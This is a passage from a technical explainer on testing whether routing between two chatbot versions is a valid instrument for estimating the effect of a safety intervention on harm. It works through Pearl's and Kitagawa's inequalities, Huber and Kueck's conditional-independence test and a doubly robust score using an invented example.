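P(Y=y, D=0 | Z=0) ≥ P(Y=y, D=0 | Z=1).

The difference between the two sides is the share of users who are compliers and have that outcome, so a violation would imply a negative number of people. In the invented example, 0.42% − 0.155% = 0.265% of all users are compliers who are harmed even with the intervention, and 0.79% − 0.26% = 0.53% are compliers who would be harmed without it. Compliers make up 40% of users, so their harm rates are 0.6625% with the intervention and 1.325% without it. The difference between these rates is the Wald ratio.

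These inequalities can fail at realistic levels of harm, but only after a large change. For version B's 0.26% to exceed version A's 0.79%, harm among B's users without the intervention would have to rise from 0.65% to above 1.975%. A direct effect that added 1.325 points to everyone's harm would turn the Wald ratio into +2.65 points. An analyst could therefore conclude, from data that still satisfy the inequalities, that an intervention that halves harm greatly increases it.

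In the other direction, harm among B's users with the intervention would have to drop from 0.70% to below 0.26% to prove the instrument invalid. The calmer tone from the first section, which lowers everyone's harm by 0.08 points, reduces it only to 0.62%. The data then imply that compliers' harm is about 1.41% without the intervention and 0.54% with it. Both figures look plausible, but the Wald ratio is −0.86 instead of −0.66.

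The inequalities are tighter when the first stage is weak, which is convenient because a weak first stage also magnifies the bias from a direct effect. If both versions intervened equally often, monotonicity would mean that they intervened for the same people. Any difference in harm between the versions, either among people who received the intervention or among those who didn't, would then be a violation. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) points out that if the route fully determined the intervention, the data would satisfy the inequalities automatically.

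The test can still fail to detect an invalid instrument when harm is rare. Suppose version B gave the intervention to only 10% more users than version A, with the same mix of calm and distressed users among them. The calmer tone would then shift the estimate from −0.66 to −1.46 points, and the data would still satisfy every inequality.

If the data satisfy the inequalities under monotonicity, no other test of the same three columns can prove the instrument invalid. Sun (2021), in *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, credits the economist Toru Kitagawa with proving in 2015 that these inequalities are sharp, which means that whenever they hold, some valid instrument could have produced the data. Pearl's original formula is not sharp when there are more than two routes. *Instrumentality Tests Revisited* (Bonet, 2013), first published in 2001, gives an example with three values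 of the instrument that satisfies the formula, although no valid instrument could produce it.

Bonet's fuller test treats every possible dataset as a point in space. If each user can respond to the route and the intervention in only a finite number of ways, the datasets that a valid instrument can produce form a solid with flat faces, and a dataset outside that solid proves the instrument invalid. Sharma turns the test into a standard optimisation problem, although the computation grows very quickly with the number of routes and levels. A company comparing three or more versions should use this test or check the versions in pairs with the monotone inequalities.

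### Allowing for chance and covariates

A log is only a sample, so an inequality can fail by chance. Wang and colleagues turn each of Pearl's original inequalities into a comparison of two proportions. For the first inequality, they define a variable Q. On version B, Q is 1 if the user went without the intervention and came to harm. On version A, Q is 1 unless the user went without the intervention and stayed unharmed. The inequality holds exactly when Q=1 is no more common on B than on A, which a one-sided test can check. In the invented example, the share with Q=1 is 0.26% on B and 20.79% on A.

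Running four tests would normally require dividing the significance level by four. Wang and colleagues show that dividing by two is enough, because the four sums always add up to 2, so at most two of them can be at their limit of 1. If the company knows it assigned the route at random, a rejection also shows the sign of the direct effect. For example, if the first inequality fails, version B raises harm on average among users without the intervention.

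Economists developed tests for the sharper inequalities. Kitagawa's 2015 test works with any kind of outcome, such as a severity score, and checks whether the inequalities hold for every range of scores. It finds the largest violation, then resamples the data repeatedly to test whether chance could explain it. A severity score can reveal more than a yes-or-no label, because a direct effect might turn mild harm into moderate harm without changing how many conversations count as harmful.

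Also in 2015, Martin Huber and Giovanni Mellace tested a weaker assumption, which requires only that the average potential outcomes of always-takers, never-takers and compliers be unrelated to the instrument. The difference matters when the outcome is a score, but hardly when it is a yes-or-no label, because a label's average determines its whole distribution. In 2017, Ismael Mourifié and Yuanyuan Wan rewrote Kitagawa's inequalities as conditions on averages, which analysts could test with existing software. Sun later made the test more powerful by concentrating on the inequalities that are close to failing.

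If routing is random only given covariates such as region and hour, the inequalities need to hold only among requests that share them, so a test on the pooled data could reject a valid instrument. Splitting the data by covariates can also expose violations that pooling hides. In the invented example, if the company could identify its calm users, harm among those without the intervention on version B would have to rise only from 0.2% to above 0.3% to break an inequality. But with 50,000 calm users on each route, that limit corresponds to just 90 harmful conversations, so chance could easily hide a small excess.

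Splitting the data too finely makes any test useless. Wang and colleagues tested whether growing up near a four-year college, a well-known instrument for the effect of education on earnings, was valid in data on 3,010 men. When they split the data by work experience into 24 groups, they rejected the instrument, with a p-value of 0.010 for one of the inequalities. Adding race raised this to 0.132. Adding region produced 819 groups and a p-value of 1.000. The extra covariates may have removed real confounding, but with fewer than four men per group on average, the test could hardly have detected a violation. They also warn against keeping only the groups that pass and declaring the instrument valid for them.

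*Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (Carr and Kitagawa, 2023) avoids splitting the data by assuming that covariates shift the outcome linearly and are unrelated to its unlogged causes. Carr and Kitagawa estimate the covariates' contribution, subtract it from each outcome and test the remainder, the partial residual. If the instrument is valid, then among requests with the same chance of receiving the intervention, the route should make no further difference to the residuals or the intervention. As that chance rises, the share of all requests that receive the intervention and have a residual in any given range should never fall, and the corresponding share without the intervention should never rise. Carr and Kitagawa tested three published instruments this way and rejected one.

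The method assumes a continuous outcome, so it would suit a severity score better than a harm label. It would also require a linear relation between severity and the covariates, which may include hundreds of numbers from a prompt's embedding, so a rejection might only mean that the relation is not linear. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* describes an alternative, the R package montest, which uses machine learning to find the groups where a violation is most likely.

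### A direct effect that passes, and a Bayesian response

In 2011, Palmer and colleagues constructed a simple case in which Pearl's inequalities miss a serious violation. In Sharma's version, half the people have Z=1, and half have an unlogged trait U. The chance of treatment is 5%, plus 10 percentage points for Z=1 and 10 for U. The chance of the outcome is 10%, plus 5 points for treatment, 10 for U and 5 for the direct effect of Z=1.

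The direct effect of 5 points violates the exclusion restriction, but the test does not reject the instrument because the largest of Pearl's four sums is 92.5%, below the limit of 100%. The Wald ratio is 55 points, eleven times the true effect of 5. If the direct effect were 20 points, that sum would be 104.5% and the test would reject the instrument.

The sharper inequalities do detect the invalid instrument in this case. Untreated people with the outcome make up 13.25% of those with Z=0 and 15.75% of those with Z=1, and under monotonicity this share cannot increase. In a sample of 2,000, however, that 2.5-point increase would be only about 1.6 standard errors. With a direct effect of one percentage point, the data would satisfy even the sharper inequalities, but the estimate would still triple.

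Sharma responds by asking how likely an instrument is to be valid once it has passed. The method describes each possible causal model by the shares of people who respond in each possible way. When each variable has two values, a person's treatment can respond to the instrument in four ways. The outcome can respond to the treatment in four ways if the exclusion restriction holds, and to the treatment and instrument together in sixteen ways if it does not. Sharma calculates how probable the observed data are under each model, averages this probability separately over all valid models and all invalid ones, and divides the average for the valid models by the average for the invalid ones.

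The result is called the validity ratio. A ratio of 20 means that the odds of validity are 20 times higher after seeing the data than before. The ratio can exceed 1 because invalid models can produce many more kinds of data, so on average they assign less probability to any dataset that a valid model could also produce.

On 2,000 simulated records from a version of Palmer's example without the direct effect, the ratio was 20.1. For the two invalid versions, it was 0.13 and 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Sharma's draft assigns the lower figure to the smaller direct effect, but the likelihoods printed beside the figures fit the opposite order. The version with the smaller direct effect, which passes Pearl's test, therefore probably had the ratio of 0.13, which is moderate evidence against the instrument, at odds of about 7 to 1.

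Sharma then simulated 1,600 models with 50,000 records each. When only the exclusion restriction failed and the first stage was below 50 points, the ratio was consistently below 1, even for small violations. Non-random assignment was harder to detect, and the method failed to detect it once the first stage reached 30 points. The ratio averaged only 1.8 for valid instruments, so even a valid instrument usually gains little support. The smallest violation simulated was a direct effect of 10 points, over a hundred times the size of the tone effect in the invented example.

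The ratio also depends on how plausible each model seemed before seeing the data. Sharma treats all models within a class as equally likely, which implies that on average about half of all people have the outcome. This is a poor starting point for harm that affects fewer than 1% of conversations. A company could choose a more realistic prior, but that choice might determine the result. With the calmer tone in the invented example, a valid and an invalid model fit the data exactly equally well, so more conversations could not show which is right.

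### Continuous interventions

All these tests need an intervention with a limited number of levels. Some safety measures vary continuously, such as the strength of an adjustment to the model's internal activity or how long the model thinks before it answers. Pearl conjectured that no test exists for continuous interventions without further assumptions, and Gunsilius (2019) proved it in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*.

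The proof shows that if the intervention is continuous, a valid instrument could have produced any data at all. Even if version B directly affects harm, we can always construct a population in which every user would get a different dose on each route, while the distribution of doses on each route matches the log. In this population, a user's type and dose together identify the route, so any effect of the route can be redescribed as an effect of the dose on that type of user, and the exclusion restriction holds.

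The same method fails for an on/off intervention. In the invented example, 80% of users go without the intervention under version A and 40% under version B. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of users would go without it under both. The route doesn't change whether these users get the intervention, so if the instrument is valid, the route cannot change their harm.

Gunsilius's result holds even with unlimited data. Any test that rejects valid instruments at most 5% of the time will also detect invalid ones at most 5% of the time. But the invented population must have doses that jump erratically between users and routes. If small changes in the route or dose can have only small effects, or if effects always go in one direction, some data can again prove an instrument invalid. Gunsilius warns that practical tests based on these assumptions alone are unlikely to be powerful.

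*Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a usable test from a stronger assumption. It assumes that the outcome is the sum of a function of the treatment, a contribution from unlogged causes and independent noise. The paper's auxiliary-based independence test first estimates the function by requiring that the remainder, which is the outcome minus the function, averages zero at every value of the instrument. If the instrument is valid and varied enough to determine the function, the remainder contains only unlogged causes and noise, so its whole distribution, not just its average, should be unrelated to the instrument. The test estimates the function on one part of the data and checks independence on the rest.

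This test has serious limitations for routing. It cannot detect a direct effect that is a linear function of the instrument's effect on the treatment. With only two routes, every direct effect has this form, because a straight line fits any two points. The test would therefore miss any violation of the exclusion restriction when routing is random between two versions of a chatbot. With many routes, it could detect some violations, but not if all the relationships are linear.

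The test also does not suit a yes-or-no harm label, which cannot be the sum of a smooth function and independent noise. In the invented example, the remainder takes one pair of values for users with the intervention and another pair for users without it. Because the intervention is more common on version B, the remainder's distribution differs between routes, and with enough data the test would reject a valid instrument.

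### When a log reduces graded handling to on or off

Simplifying a graded intervention to on or off lets a company use the simpler tests, but Sun shows that it can make a valid instrument invalid. In Sun's example, the treatment has levels 0, 1 and 2, and higher levels raise the outcome. Changing the instrument moves 10% of people from level 0 to level 1 and 40% from level 1 to level 2, and the instrument affects the outcome only through the level.

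Now suppose the data record only whether the level is at least 1. The 40% who move from level 1 to level 2 count as treated both before and after, but their outcomes change, so the instrument appears to affect them directly. The share of people who count as treated and have a middling outcome drops from 40% to 10%, which violates the inequalities.

The college instrument may have been rejected because the treatment was coarsened. Kitagawa rejected it, without covariates, when the treatment was having at least 16 years of education. Sun used the same data but kept the number of years as recorded, and got p-values between 0.96 and 0.98. This is only weak evidence that coarsening caused the rejection, because the part of Sun's test that involves earnings uses only the men with the lowest or highest number of years, and very few men were in either group. Coarsening may also explain some of the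 failures that Sharma found among instruments from economics journals, because that analysis reduced every variable to two values.

Safety handling often comes in grades. A chatbot might add a helpline number to its answer, switch to a special mode, or bring in a human reviewer, and the log might record all three as D=1. Suppose the intervention in the invented example is a mild grade. Version B gives it to the compliers, but gives the 20% of users who would already receive it under version A a stronger grade that cuts harm by three quarters instead of half. Harm under version B would drop from 0.68% to about 0.60%, and the Wald ratio would change from −0.66 to −0.86. This is almost the same error as the calmer tone produced, and the on/off data would again pass every inequality.

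Coarsening does no harm if the route only affects whether a user crosses the line between off and on, or if all grades above the line have the same effect. Otherwise, the analyst should test the grades directly. With two routes, ordered grades and monotonicity, Sun's conditions require that, for each outcome, the share of users at the highest grade does not fall from route A to route B and the share at the lowest grade does not rise. The share of users at or below any grade must not rise either. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) derives the sharp version of these conditions, which uses all the information in the data about the intermediate grades. All of these tests require a log that records which grade each user received.

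## What does it show if route and harm are independent once the intervention and covariates are fixed?

The inequalities in the previous section miss most invalid instruments because they allow for any hidden cause, however strong. A stricter test compares users who have the same covariates and intervention status but took different routes. If the route affects harm only through the intervention, one might expect harm to be equally common on each route among these users.

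Huber and Kueck (2022) prove that, under a few assumptions, equal harm across routes would mean both that the instrument is valid and that the intervention is unconfounded, or as good as random once the covariates are held fixed. The company would then not need an instrument. It could compare users with and without the intervention and adjust for the covariates.

### The theorem and its assumptions

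The theorem assumes no reverse causation, meaning that harm does not affect the intervention, the covariates or the route, and the intervention does not affect the covariates or the route. The order of events in the log mostly guarantees this, but the assumption can fail when a label covers a whole conversation. For example, if a user comes to harm at the third message and the chatbot switches to the special mode at the fifth, the harm may have caused the intervention.

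The route must also be related to the intervention among requests with the same covariates, which is the first-stage condition. The remaining assumption is faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only if the causal graph implies it, and not because effects along different paths cancel exactly. As usual, one user's intervention must not affect another user's harm, and the intervention must be the same for everyone who gets it.

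Writing ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given", the theorem is

If harm is independent of the route once the intervention and covariates are fixed, then, given the covariates, the harm that would occur with or without the intervention is independent of the route and independent of whether the intervention was applied. The converse also holds. In symbols, Y ⊥ Z | D=d, X for d = 0, 1 ⟺ Y(d) ⊥ Z | X and Y(d) ⊥ D | X for d = 0, 1, where Y is harm, Z is the route, D is whether the intervention was applied, X is the covariates, and Y(d) is the harm that would occur if D were set to d.

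The left-hand side contains only logged variables, so an analyst can test it. On the right, the first statement is that the instrument is valid and the second is that the intervention is unconfounded. Validity here is weaker than in the first section because it does not include monotonicity and it allows an unlogged factor to influence both the route and the intervention, as long as that factor is unrelated to harm. Huber and Kueck therefore use the route only to run the test, and estimate the effect by ordinary adjustment.

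The proof depends on which paths in the causal graph could connect route (Z) and harm (Y). One runs through the intervention (D), and holding D fixed blocks it. Another would be a direct arrow from route to harm or an unlogged cause of both, but either would make the instrument invalid. The last is Z → D ← U → Y, where U is a confounder of the intervention and harm. D is a collider on this path, so the path is closed unless the analyst holds D fixed.

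If the instrument is valid and there is no confounder, route and harm are independent once the intervention and covariates are fixed. Conversely, if they are independent, faithfulness implies that no path between them is open. The instrument must then be valid. There must also be no confounder, because the first stage is an arrow from Z to D and a confounder would complete the path from there to harm.

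The argument fails if route doesn't affect who gets the intervention (the first stage), and if that effect is weak, passing the test provides almost no evidence. In the variant of the invented example where version B intervenes for only 10% more users than version A, harm among users without the intervention would be 0.99% under A and 0.94% under B. With 100,000 conversations on each route, that difference is less than one standard error, and so is the difference among users with the intervention. The test would usually pass, even though simply comparing users with and without the intervention would capture less than half of the true effect.

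Huber and Kueck also prove a version for averages. If the route shifts the average level of the intervention, and average harm does not depend on the route once D and X are fixed, then the average potential outcomes are unrelated to both the route and the intervention, given X. This is enough to estimate an average effect. The two versions are the same for a yes-or-no harm label and an on/off intervention. They differ for a severity score, because a route might turn some mild and some severe cases into moderate ones and leave the average unchanged.

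### Valid instruments fail the test

In the original invented example, the instrument is valid, but unlogged distress confounds the intervention. Within each intervention status, the two routes look like this:

| | Distressed share, version A | Distressed share, version B | Harm, version A | Harm, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 43.75% | 25% | 0.9875% | 0.65% |
| With the intervention | 75% | 66.7% | 0.775% | 0.70% |

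Harm differs between the routes in both rows because the mix of users differs. Without the intervention, a distressed user's risk is 1.8 points higher than a calm user's, and the distressed share is 18.75 points lower under B. The product of these two figures, 0.3375 points, accounts for the whole difference between the routes. With 100,000 conversations on each route, this difference is more than six standard errors, so the test would almost certainly reject a valid instrument.

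A company uses an instrument because it suspects that an unlogged factor confounds the intervention's effect on harm. If it is right, the test rejects independence whether or not the instrument is valid. Sharma makes the same objection to testing whether the instrument and the outcome are independent given the treatment, and concludes that a valid instrument need not pass. It would therefore be a serious mistake to discard a routing instrument because harm differs between routes among users with the same intervention status.

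If the company has other grounds for believing the instrument valid, it can use the differences to study selection into the intervention. *Simple Tests for Selection* (Black, Joo and colleagues, 2020) assumes a valid instrument with monotonicity and uses it to measure how far people who take a treatment differ from those who don't. In the invented example, compliers' harm rate without the intervention is 1.325%, as the previous section calculated. Everyone without the intervention under B is a never-taker, and their harm rate is 0.65%. Without the intervention, the users who receive it only under version B would therefore be about twice as likely to come to harm as those who receive it under neither version.

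We cannot tell from the differences whether the route also has a direct effect. The calmer tone from the first section lowers everyone's harm under B by 0.08 points, so it would increase the differences from 0.34 to 0.42 points without the intervention and from 0.075 to 0.155 with it. Someone who saw only the larger differences could attribute them entirely to a stronger confounder.

Geneticists meet the same problem when they study how a gene variant affects a disease among people with the same value of some other trait. *Adjusting for collider bias in genetic association studies using instrumental variable methods* describes a correction based on the approximation

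observed association = direct effect + b × effect of the variant on the trait,

where b measures the bias from holding the trait fixed. Researchers can estimate b because they have a very large number of variants, if they assume that the variants' direct effects are unrelated to their effects on the trait. A company with two versions has one such equation for each intervention status, and each contains an unknown direct effect and an unknown bias.

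### How an invalid instrument can pass

The two unknowns can also cancel each other out. Suppose, in another variant of the invented example, that version B itself raises the harm rate by 0.3375 percentage points for users without the intervention and by 0.075 points for users with it. The harm rate is then 0.9875% on both routes without the intervention and 0.775% on both routes with it. The test passes even though the instrument is invalid and the intervention is confounded.

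Overall harm would be 0.945% under version A and 0.86% under version B, so the Wald ratio would be −0.085 ÷ 0.4 = −0.2125 points. The simple comparison gives the same estimate, 0.775 − 0.9875 = −0.2125 points. Both are less than half the size of the intervention's true average effect, which is −0.55 points under A and −0.8125 points under B. The effect is larger under B because ordinary answers are now more harmful there, so the special mode prevents more harm.

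If harm depends on intervention status and not on the route, the difference in harm between routes equals the difference in intervention rates multiplied by the gap in harm between users with and without the intervention. Dividing by the difference in intervention rates returns that gap. The instrumental-variable estimate must therefore match the direct comparison of users with and without the intervention, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

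Huber and Kueck consider exact cancellation a very special case, because the direct effect and the confounding would have to offset each other at every value of the covariates. In the invented example, they would also have to cancel separately for users with and without the intervention. This would be extremely unlikely if the direct effects were unrelated to the confounding.

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) argues that such a cancellation need not be a coincidence. A control system, such as a thermostat, holds some variable constant against disturbances. Variables with a strong causal connection can then show almost no correlation, even when the system's parameters change. Safety teams can behave like control systems. Suppose a team tracks the harm rate in conversations outside the special mode, and stops improving version B's ordinary answers once its rate is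 no worse than version A's. Version B has fewer distressed users in this group, so its ordinary answers could be considerably worse than version A's for the same kind of user and still meet the target. The team's release rule would then produce the cancellation.

Near-cancellation is the more common danger because a test on a finite log cannot distinguish it from independence. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studies how much of the space of possible linear models comes close to violating faithfulness. In its simulations, that share grows considerably as the graph gains loops of connected variables, because effects then have more ways to offset each other.

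In the invented example, only one of the two cancellations has to happen, because the test would usually miss the difference among users with the intervention anyway. That difference is 0.075 points, about one standard error with 100,000 conversations on each route. Suppose both versions use the same script in the special mode, but B's ordinary answers are worse. The test would then miss the difference outside the mode more often than not if the direct effect there were between roughly 0.22 and 0.46 points. Effects this large would raise harm among B's users outside the mode by between a third and 70%. With only 10,000 conversations on each route, the test would find no significant difference outside the mode about half the time, even in the original example, where nothing cancels.

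Cancellation can also cause a false rejection. *Testing for the Unconfoundedness Assumption Using an Instrumental Assumption* (de Luna and Johansson, 2014) gives an example. For a simpler one with chatbots, suppose version A gave the intervention to 10% of calm users and 40% of distressed ones, and version B to 60% and 30%. Across both versions, each kind of user would have a 35% chance of getting it, so the simple comparison would give the correct −0.55. But harm outside the mode would be 0.92% under A and 1.35% under B, so the test would reject. This example badly violates monotonicity, so a false rejection of this kind is a less realistic worry than a misleading pass.

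### The four cases

| Instrument | Intervention | Test result with enough data | Usable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Unconfounded | Pass | Ordinary adjustment |
| Valid | Confounded | Rejection | Wald ratio, if monotonicity holds |
| Invalid | Unconfounded | Rejection | Adjustment within each version |
| Invalid | Confounded | Rejection, unless the two biases cancel | Neither |

With enough data, a pass means the company can use ordinary adjustment, unless the biases have cancelled out. Adjustment is usually better than the instrument. If the company in the invented example logged distress, adjusting for it would give the average effect over all users, −0.55 points, with a standard error of about 0.04. The Wald ratio gives the effect on compliers only, with a standard error of 0.10.

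Analysts can report only that they found no violation, since the test might have missed one. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) applies the test to the Job Corps, an American training programme, with random assignment to the programme as the instrument. The p-value is 0.26, and the paper concludes that there is no "compelling statistical evidence" against either assumption.

A rejection is harder to act on because it fits three cases that call for different estimates. If the intervention is confounded and the instrument is valid, the company should trust the Wald ratio rather than the adjusted comparison. If the route has a direct effect on harm and the intervention is otherwise unconfounded, it should trust the adjusted comparison instead. The route then affects both the intervention and harm, so pooling the versions would bias the comparison, but the company logs the route and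 can compare users within each version. With distress logged and the direct effects from the misleading pass, this within-version comparison would correctly give −0.55 under A and −0.8125 under B.

We cannot tell from the data which case applies. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) makes the same point about a related test, where a rejection is evidence against one assumption only if the analyst is willing to maintain the others. When Huber and Kueck's test rejected in their own application, on family size and mothers' work, they thought a confounded treatment was the more likely reason because they had few covariates, but they could not rule out an invalid instrument.

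### What the company knows about the trigger

A company often knows more than an economist would about what triggers the intervention, because it wrote the rule. Suppose a classifier uses the user's first message to determine whether the special mode starts. Distress then affects the decision only through what the user writes. If the log contains the classifier's full input, the intervention is unconfounded by design once that input is fixed.

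A rejection then indicates a problem with the route as an instrument. If the company also assigned the route at random, the exclusion restriction is the only remaining assumption that could have failed. *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* describes the same reasoning for joint tests of exclusion and random assignment.

Holding a whole message fixed is difficult, so the company can instead hold fixed how likely each version was to intervene on it. It can get these two probabilities by rerunning both versions' triggers on each stored message. Among messages with the same pair of probabilities, the text has no further influence on who gets the intervention. This doesn't work if the trigger also uses information missing from the log, such as an account's trust score.

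Ordinary adjustment is enough here only if the decision to intervene is partly random, as it is when the chatbot itself decides and may decide differently on the same text. Under a fixed rule, each version always makes the same decision on a given text, so we can't compare outcomes with and without the intervention for the same text within a version. For messages that the two versions treat differently, the route determines whether the intervention happens, and no analysis can separate the effect of the route from the effect of the intervention.

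The test still works for messages that both versions treat alike. Rerunning the triggers identifies these messages, and any difference in their harm between routes is a direct effect of the route. If the invented example had fixed triggers, 60% of users would be in this group. With 100,000 conversations on each route, the calmer tone's effect of 0.08 points would be about 1.7 standard errors, so the test would fail to detect it more than half the time, even in this favourable design. The company would also have to assume that the direct effect is similar for the other 40%, on whom the Wald ratio depends.

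Triggers based on later messages cause another problem because those messages depend partly on the version's earlier answers, which makes them colliders between the route and the user's state of mind. A user who still sounds desperate after three calm answers from version B may be in a worse state than one who sounds the same after three brusque answers from version A. Adjusting for the text would then make the route correlate with distress, and the test could reject even if the intervention were the only reason that harm differs between the versions. The analysis is therefore cleanest for interventions triggered by the first message.

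A rejection of independence becomes ambiguous again if users can decline the special mode, retry with different wording or switch to another model. Whether a user stays in the mode then depends on mood, patience and trust, which are not in the log and probably affect harm. The company can avoid this by defining the intervention as the offer of the mode on the first attempt, because the trigger alone decides whether that offer is made. It would then measure the effect of offering the mode, including to people who refuse it.

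### Assuming one half to test the other

De Luna and Johansson assume that the instrument is valid, so rejecting independence is evidence that the treatment is confounded. Their example closely resembles a comparison of two chatbot versions. In 1998, unemployed people in Sweden could join one of two training programmes with similar courses and selection procedures. In a later survey, 69.5% of participants in one programme and 52% in the other said they had also practised in a real workplace. The programme is the instrument, and work practice is the treatment.

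People with work practice were 18 percentage points more likely to have a job six months later. Adjusting for background reduced the estimated effect to 12 points, with a standard error of 5. This estimate was for people who did not get the practice. How they would have fared with it was unknown, so de Luna and Johansson had to run the test only among the 969 people who did get it. The p-value was 0.18, which they interpreted as no evidence of confounding.

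With so few people and a first stage of 17.5 points, the test could easily have missed some. They also warn that a pass in one treatment group gives no information about the other. In the invented example, an analyst who tested only users with the intervention would find a difference of about one standard error and miss the difference of more than six among users without it. They argue that the instrument is valid because the two programmes are similar in every respect but one, and few pairs of chatbot versions are that alike.

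In *Wanna Get Away?*, Angrist and Rokkanen (2013) use the condition in a setting where the assignment rule is known. Boston's selective public schools admit applicants whose rank, based on an entrance exam and school grades, is above a cutoff. Rank alone decides who gets an offer, so it is the only possible source of bias when comparing applicants with and without one. Angrist and Rokkanen look for covariates that remove the link between rank and later test scores. After controlling for these covariates, rank should no longer predict scores among admitted applicants or among rejected ones.

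The covariates failed this test for applicants to seventh grade, whose most recent scores were from fourth grade. For applicants to ninth grade, who had scores from seventh and eighth grade, only one of the estimated links was statistically significant. Some of the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the covariates passed, because few ninth-grade applicants ranked above the cutoff of the most selective school.

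A safety classifier with a threshold has the same structure, with its score in place of the rank. Suppose the company found covariates, such as the topic and the account's history, and the score no longer predicted harm on either side of the threshold once they were controlled for. The company could then estimate the intervention's effect well away from the threshold, whereas regression discontinuity estimates it only at the threshold. The score cannot be one of the covariates, because no score occurs both with and without the intervention. The company seems unlikely to find such covariates, since a good distress classifier is built to pick up signs of risk that simpler covariates miss.

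### Searching a log for instruments

An algorithm can also use the theorem to find the instrument. In *Learning control variables and instruments for causal analysis in observational data*, Apfel, Hatamyar and colleagues (2024) consider each logged variable that precedes the treatment as a candidate instrument, with all the others as covariates. The algorithm keeps candidates with a strong first stage and runs the conditional independence test on each. If at least one passes, the algorithm classifies the treatment as unconfounded given the remaining variables.

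They tried it on data from an Oregon experiment in which a lottery gave low-income adults the chance to apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The data covered 23,762 people and 218 characteristics recorded before the lottery. The algorithm selected the lottery as the only valid instrument for the effect of insurance on visits to the doctor, with p-values between 0.74 and nearly 1. For the number of prescriptions, one of the three machine-learning methods gave a p-value of 0.15, below the 0.3 they required.

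This demonstration is weaker than it seems. Every other candidate failed the requirement that most people in the data have a realistic chance of either value, so the demonstration didn't test whether the algorithm can tell a good instrument from a bad one. Its conclusion that enrolment in Medicaid was unconfounded is also surprising, because people decided for themselves whether to apply. Either the 218 characteristics capture everything relevant to that decision, or the test missed what they left out.

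Apfel and colleagues say their procedure reverses the usual burden of proof, because it starts from the hypothesis that the effect cannot be estimated. But they drop that hypothesis whenever the test fails to reject even one candidate, which happens easily in small samples. They prove that the resulting error disappears as the sample grows, and caution that the method may need a large sample. In a routing log with harm below 1%, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of harmful conversations than to the total.

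Searching a log for a candidate that passes makes this worse, because each additional candidate, such as the region, hour, server, app version or account age, is another chance to pass by luck. If several pass, the algorithm picks the one with the highest p-value, which can favour candidates whose violations are hardest to detect. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (2026) warns that a similar search may find assumptions that the data cannot reject rather than assumptions that hold, and recommends testing a choice the analyst has already justified on other grounds. For a routing log, that means choosing the candidate from knowledge of how the company assigns requests, before looking at harm.

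## How does a doubly robust test of conditional independence work?

To test the condition in the previous section, an analyst compares conversations that took different routes but share the same covariates and intervention status. The invented example has no covariates, so the analyst can subtract directly. Harm is 0.3375 points lower under version B among users without the intervention and 0.075 points lower among users with it. In a real log, few conversations match on every covariate, so the analyst needs models that predict harm and a test that tolerates errors in those models.

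Huber and Kueck adapt a 1990s method for estimating treatment effects. They use the route as the treatment and the intervention as another covariate, then estimate the average difference in harm between routes. If harm does not depend on the route once the intervention and covariates are fixed, this average is zero. In the invented example, 60% of conversations go without the intervention, so the average difference is 0.6 × (−0.3375) + 0.4 × (−0.075) = −0.2325 points.

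### From two models to one number

The outcome model predicts harm from the route, the intervention and the covariates. For each conversation, the analyst uses it to predict the chance of harm under version B, μ₁, and under version A, μ₀, keeping the intervention status at its recorded value both times.

The route model predicts p, the probability that a conversation was on version B given its covariates and whether it received the intervention. This differs from the probability of being assigned to version B. In the invented example, the load balancer splits requests evenly, but version B intervenes more often, so p is 3/4 for conversations with the intervention and 1/3 for those without it. A company therefore has to estimate p even if it assigned routes at random, unless it can calculate p by rerunning both versions' triggers.

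The score combines the two models with what actually happened:

score = μ₁ − μ₀ + Z × (Y − μ₁) ÷ p − (1 − Z) × (Y − μ₀) ÷ (1 − p).

The difference μ₁ − μ₀ is the outcome model's estimate. The other terms correct it by the amount that actual harm differed from the prediction. Only one correction applies to each conversation, because Z is 1 on version B and 0 on version A. Dividing by p adjusts for the uneven split between versions. A third of the conversations without the intervention were on version B, so the correction for each of them is multiplied by three.

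The division also means p must not be too close to 0 or 1. Huber and Kueck drop observations with p below 1% in their simulations, because a few very large scores could otherwise dominate the average.

A flexible model partly memorises the data it is fitted to. If that data includes a harmful conversation, the model's prediction for that conversation will be too high and the correction too small. To avoid this, the analyst uses cross-fitting, which means dividing the log into, say, five parts, fitting both models on four of them, calculating scores on the fifth, and repeating this until every part has been scored. Conversations by the same user should stay in the same part, or the models will be fitted to data from the users they are used to score.

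The test statistic is the average score divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. At the 5% level, the test rejects independence if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

With 100,000 conversations on each route, the invented log contains 1,625 harmful ones. A harmful conversation under version B without the intervention scores −0.003375 + (1 − 0.0065) ÷ (1/3), or about 2.98. A harmless one in the same group scores about −0.02. The table shows how much the harmful conversations in each group contribute to the variance of the scores.

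| | Harmful conversations | Score of each | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, no intervention | 790 | −1.49 | 24% |
| Version B, no intervention | 260 | +2.98 | 32% |
| Version A, intervention | 155 | −3.97 | 34% |
| Version B, intervention | 420 | +1.32 | 10% |

The other 198,375 conversations contribute less than 1% of the variance. A third of the variance comes from 155 conversations, because version A seldom intervenes and each of these conversations represents four. How well the test can detect a change in harm therefore depends on both the number of harmful conversations and how they are spread over the groups.

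The standard error is about 0.043 points, so the statistic is −0.2325 ÷ 0.043, or about −5.4, and the test rejects. Unlogged distress causes the rejection, since the instrument in this example is valid. The difference among users without the intervention is alone 6.3 standard errors. Averaging it with the smaller and noisier difference among the other users weakens the evidence slightly.

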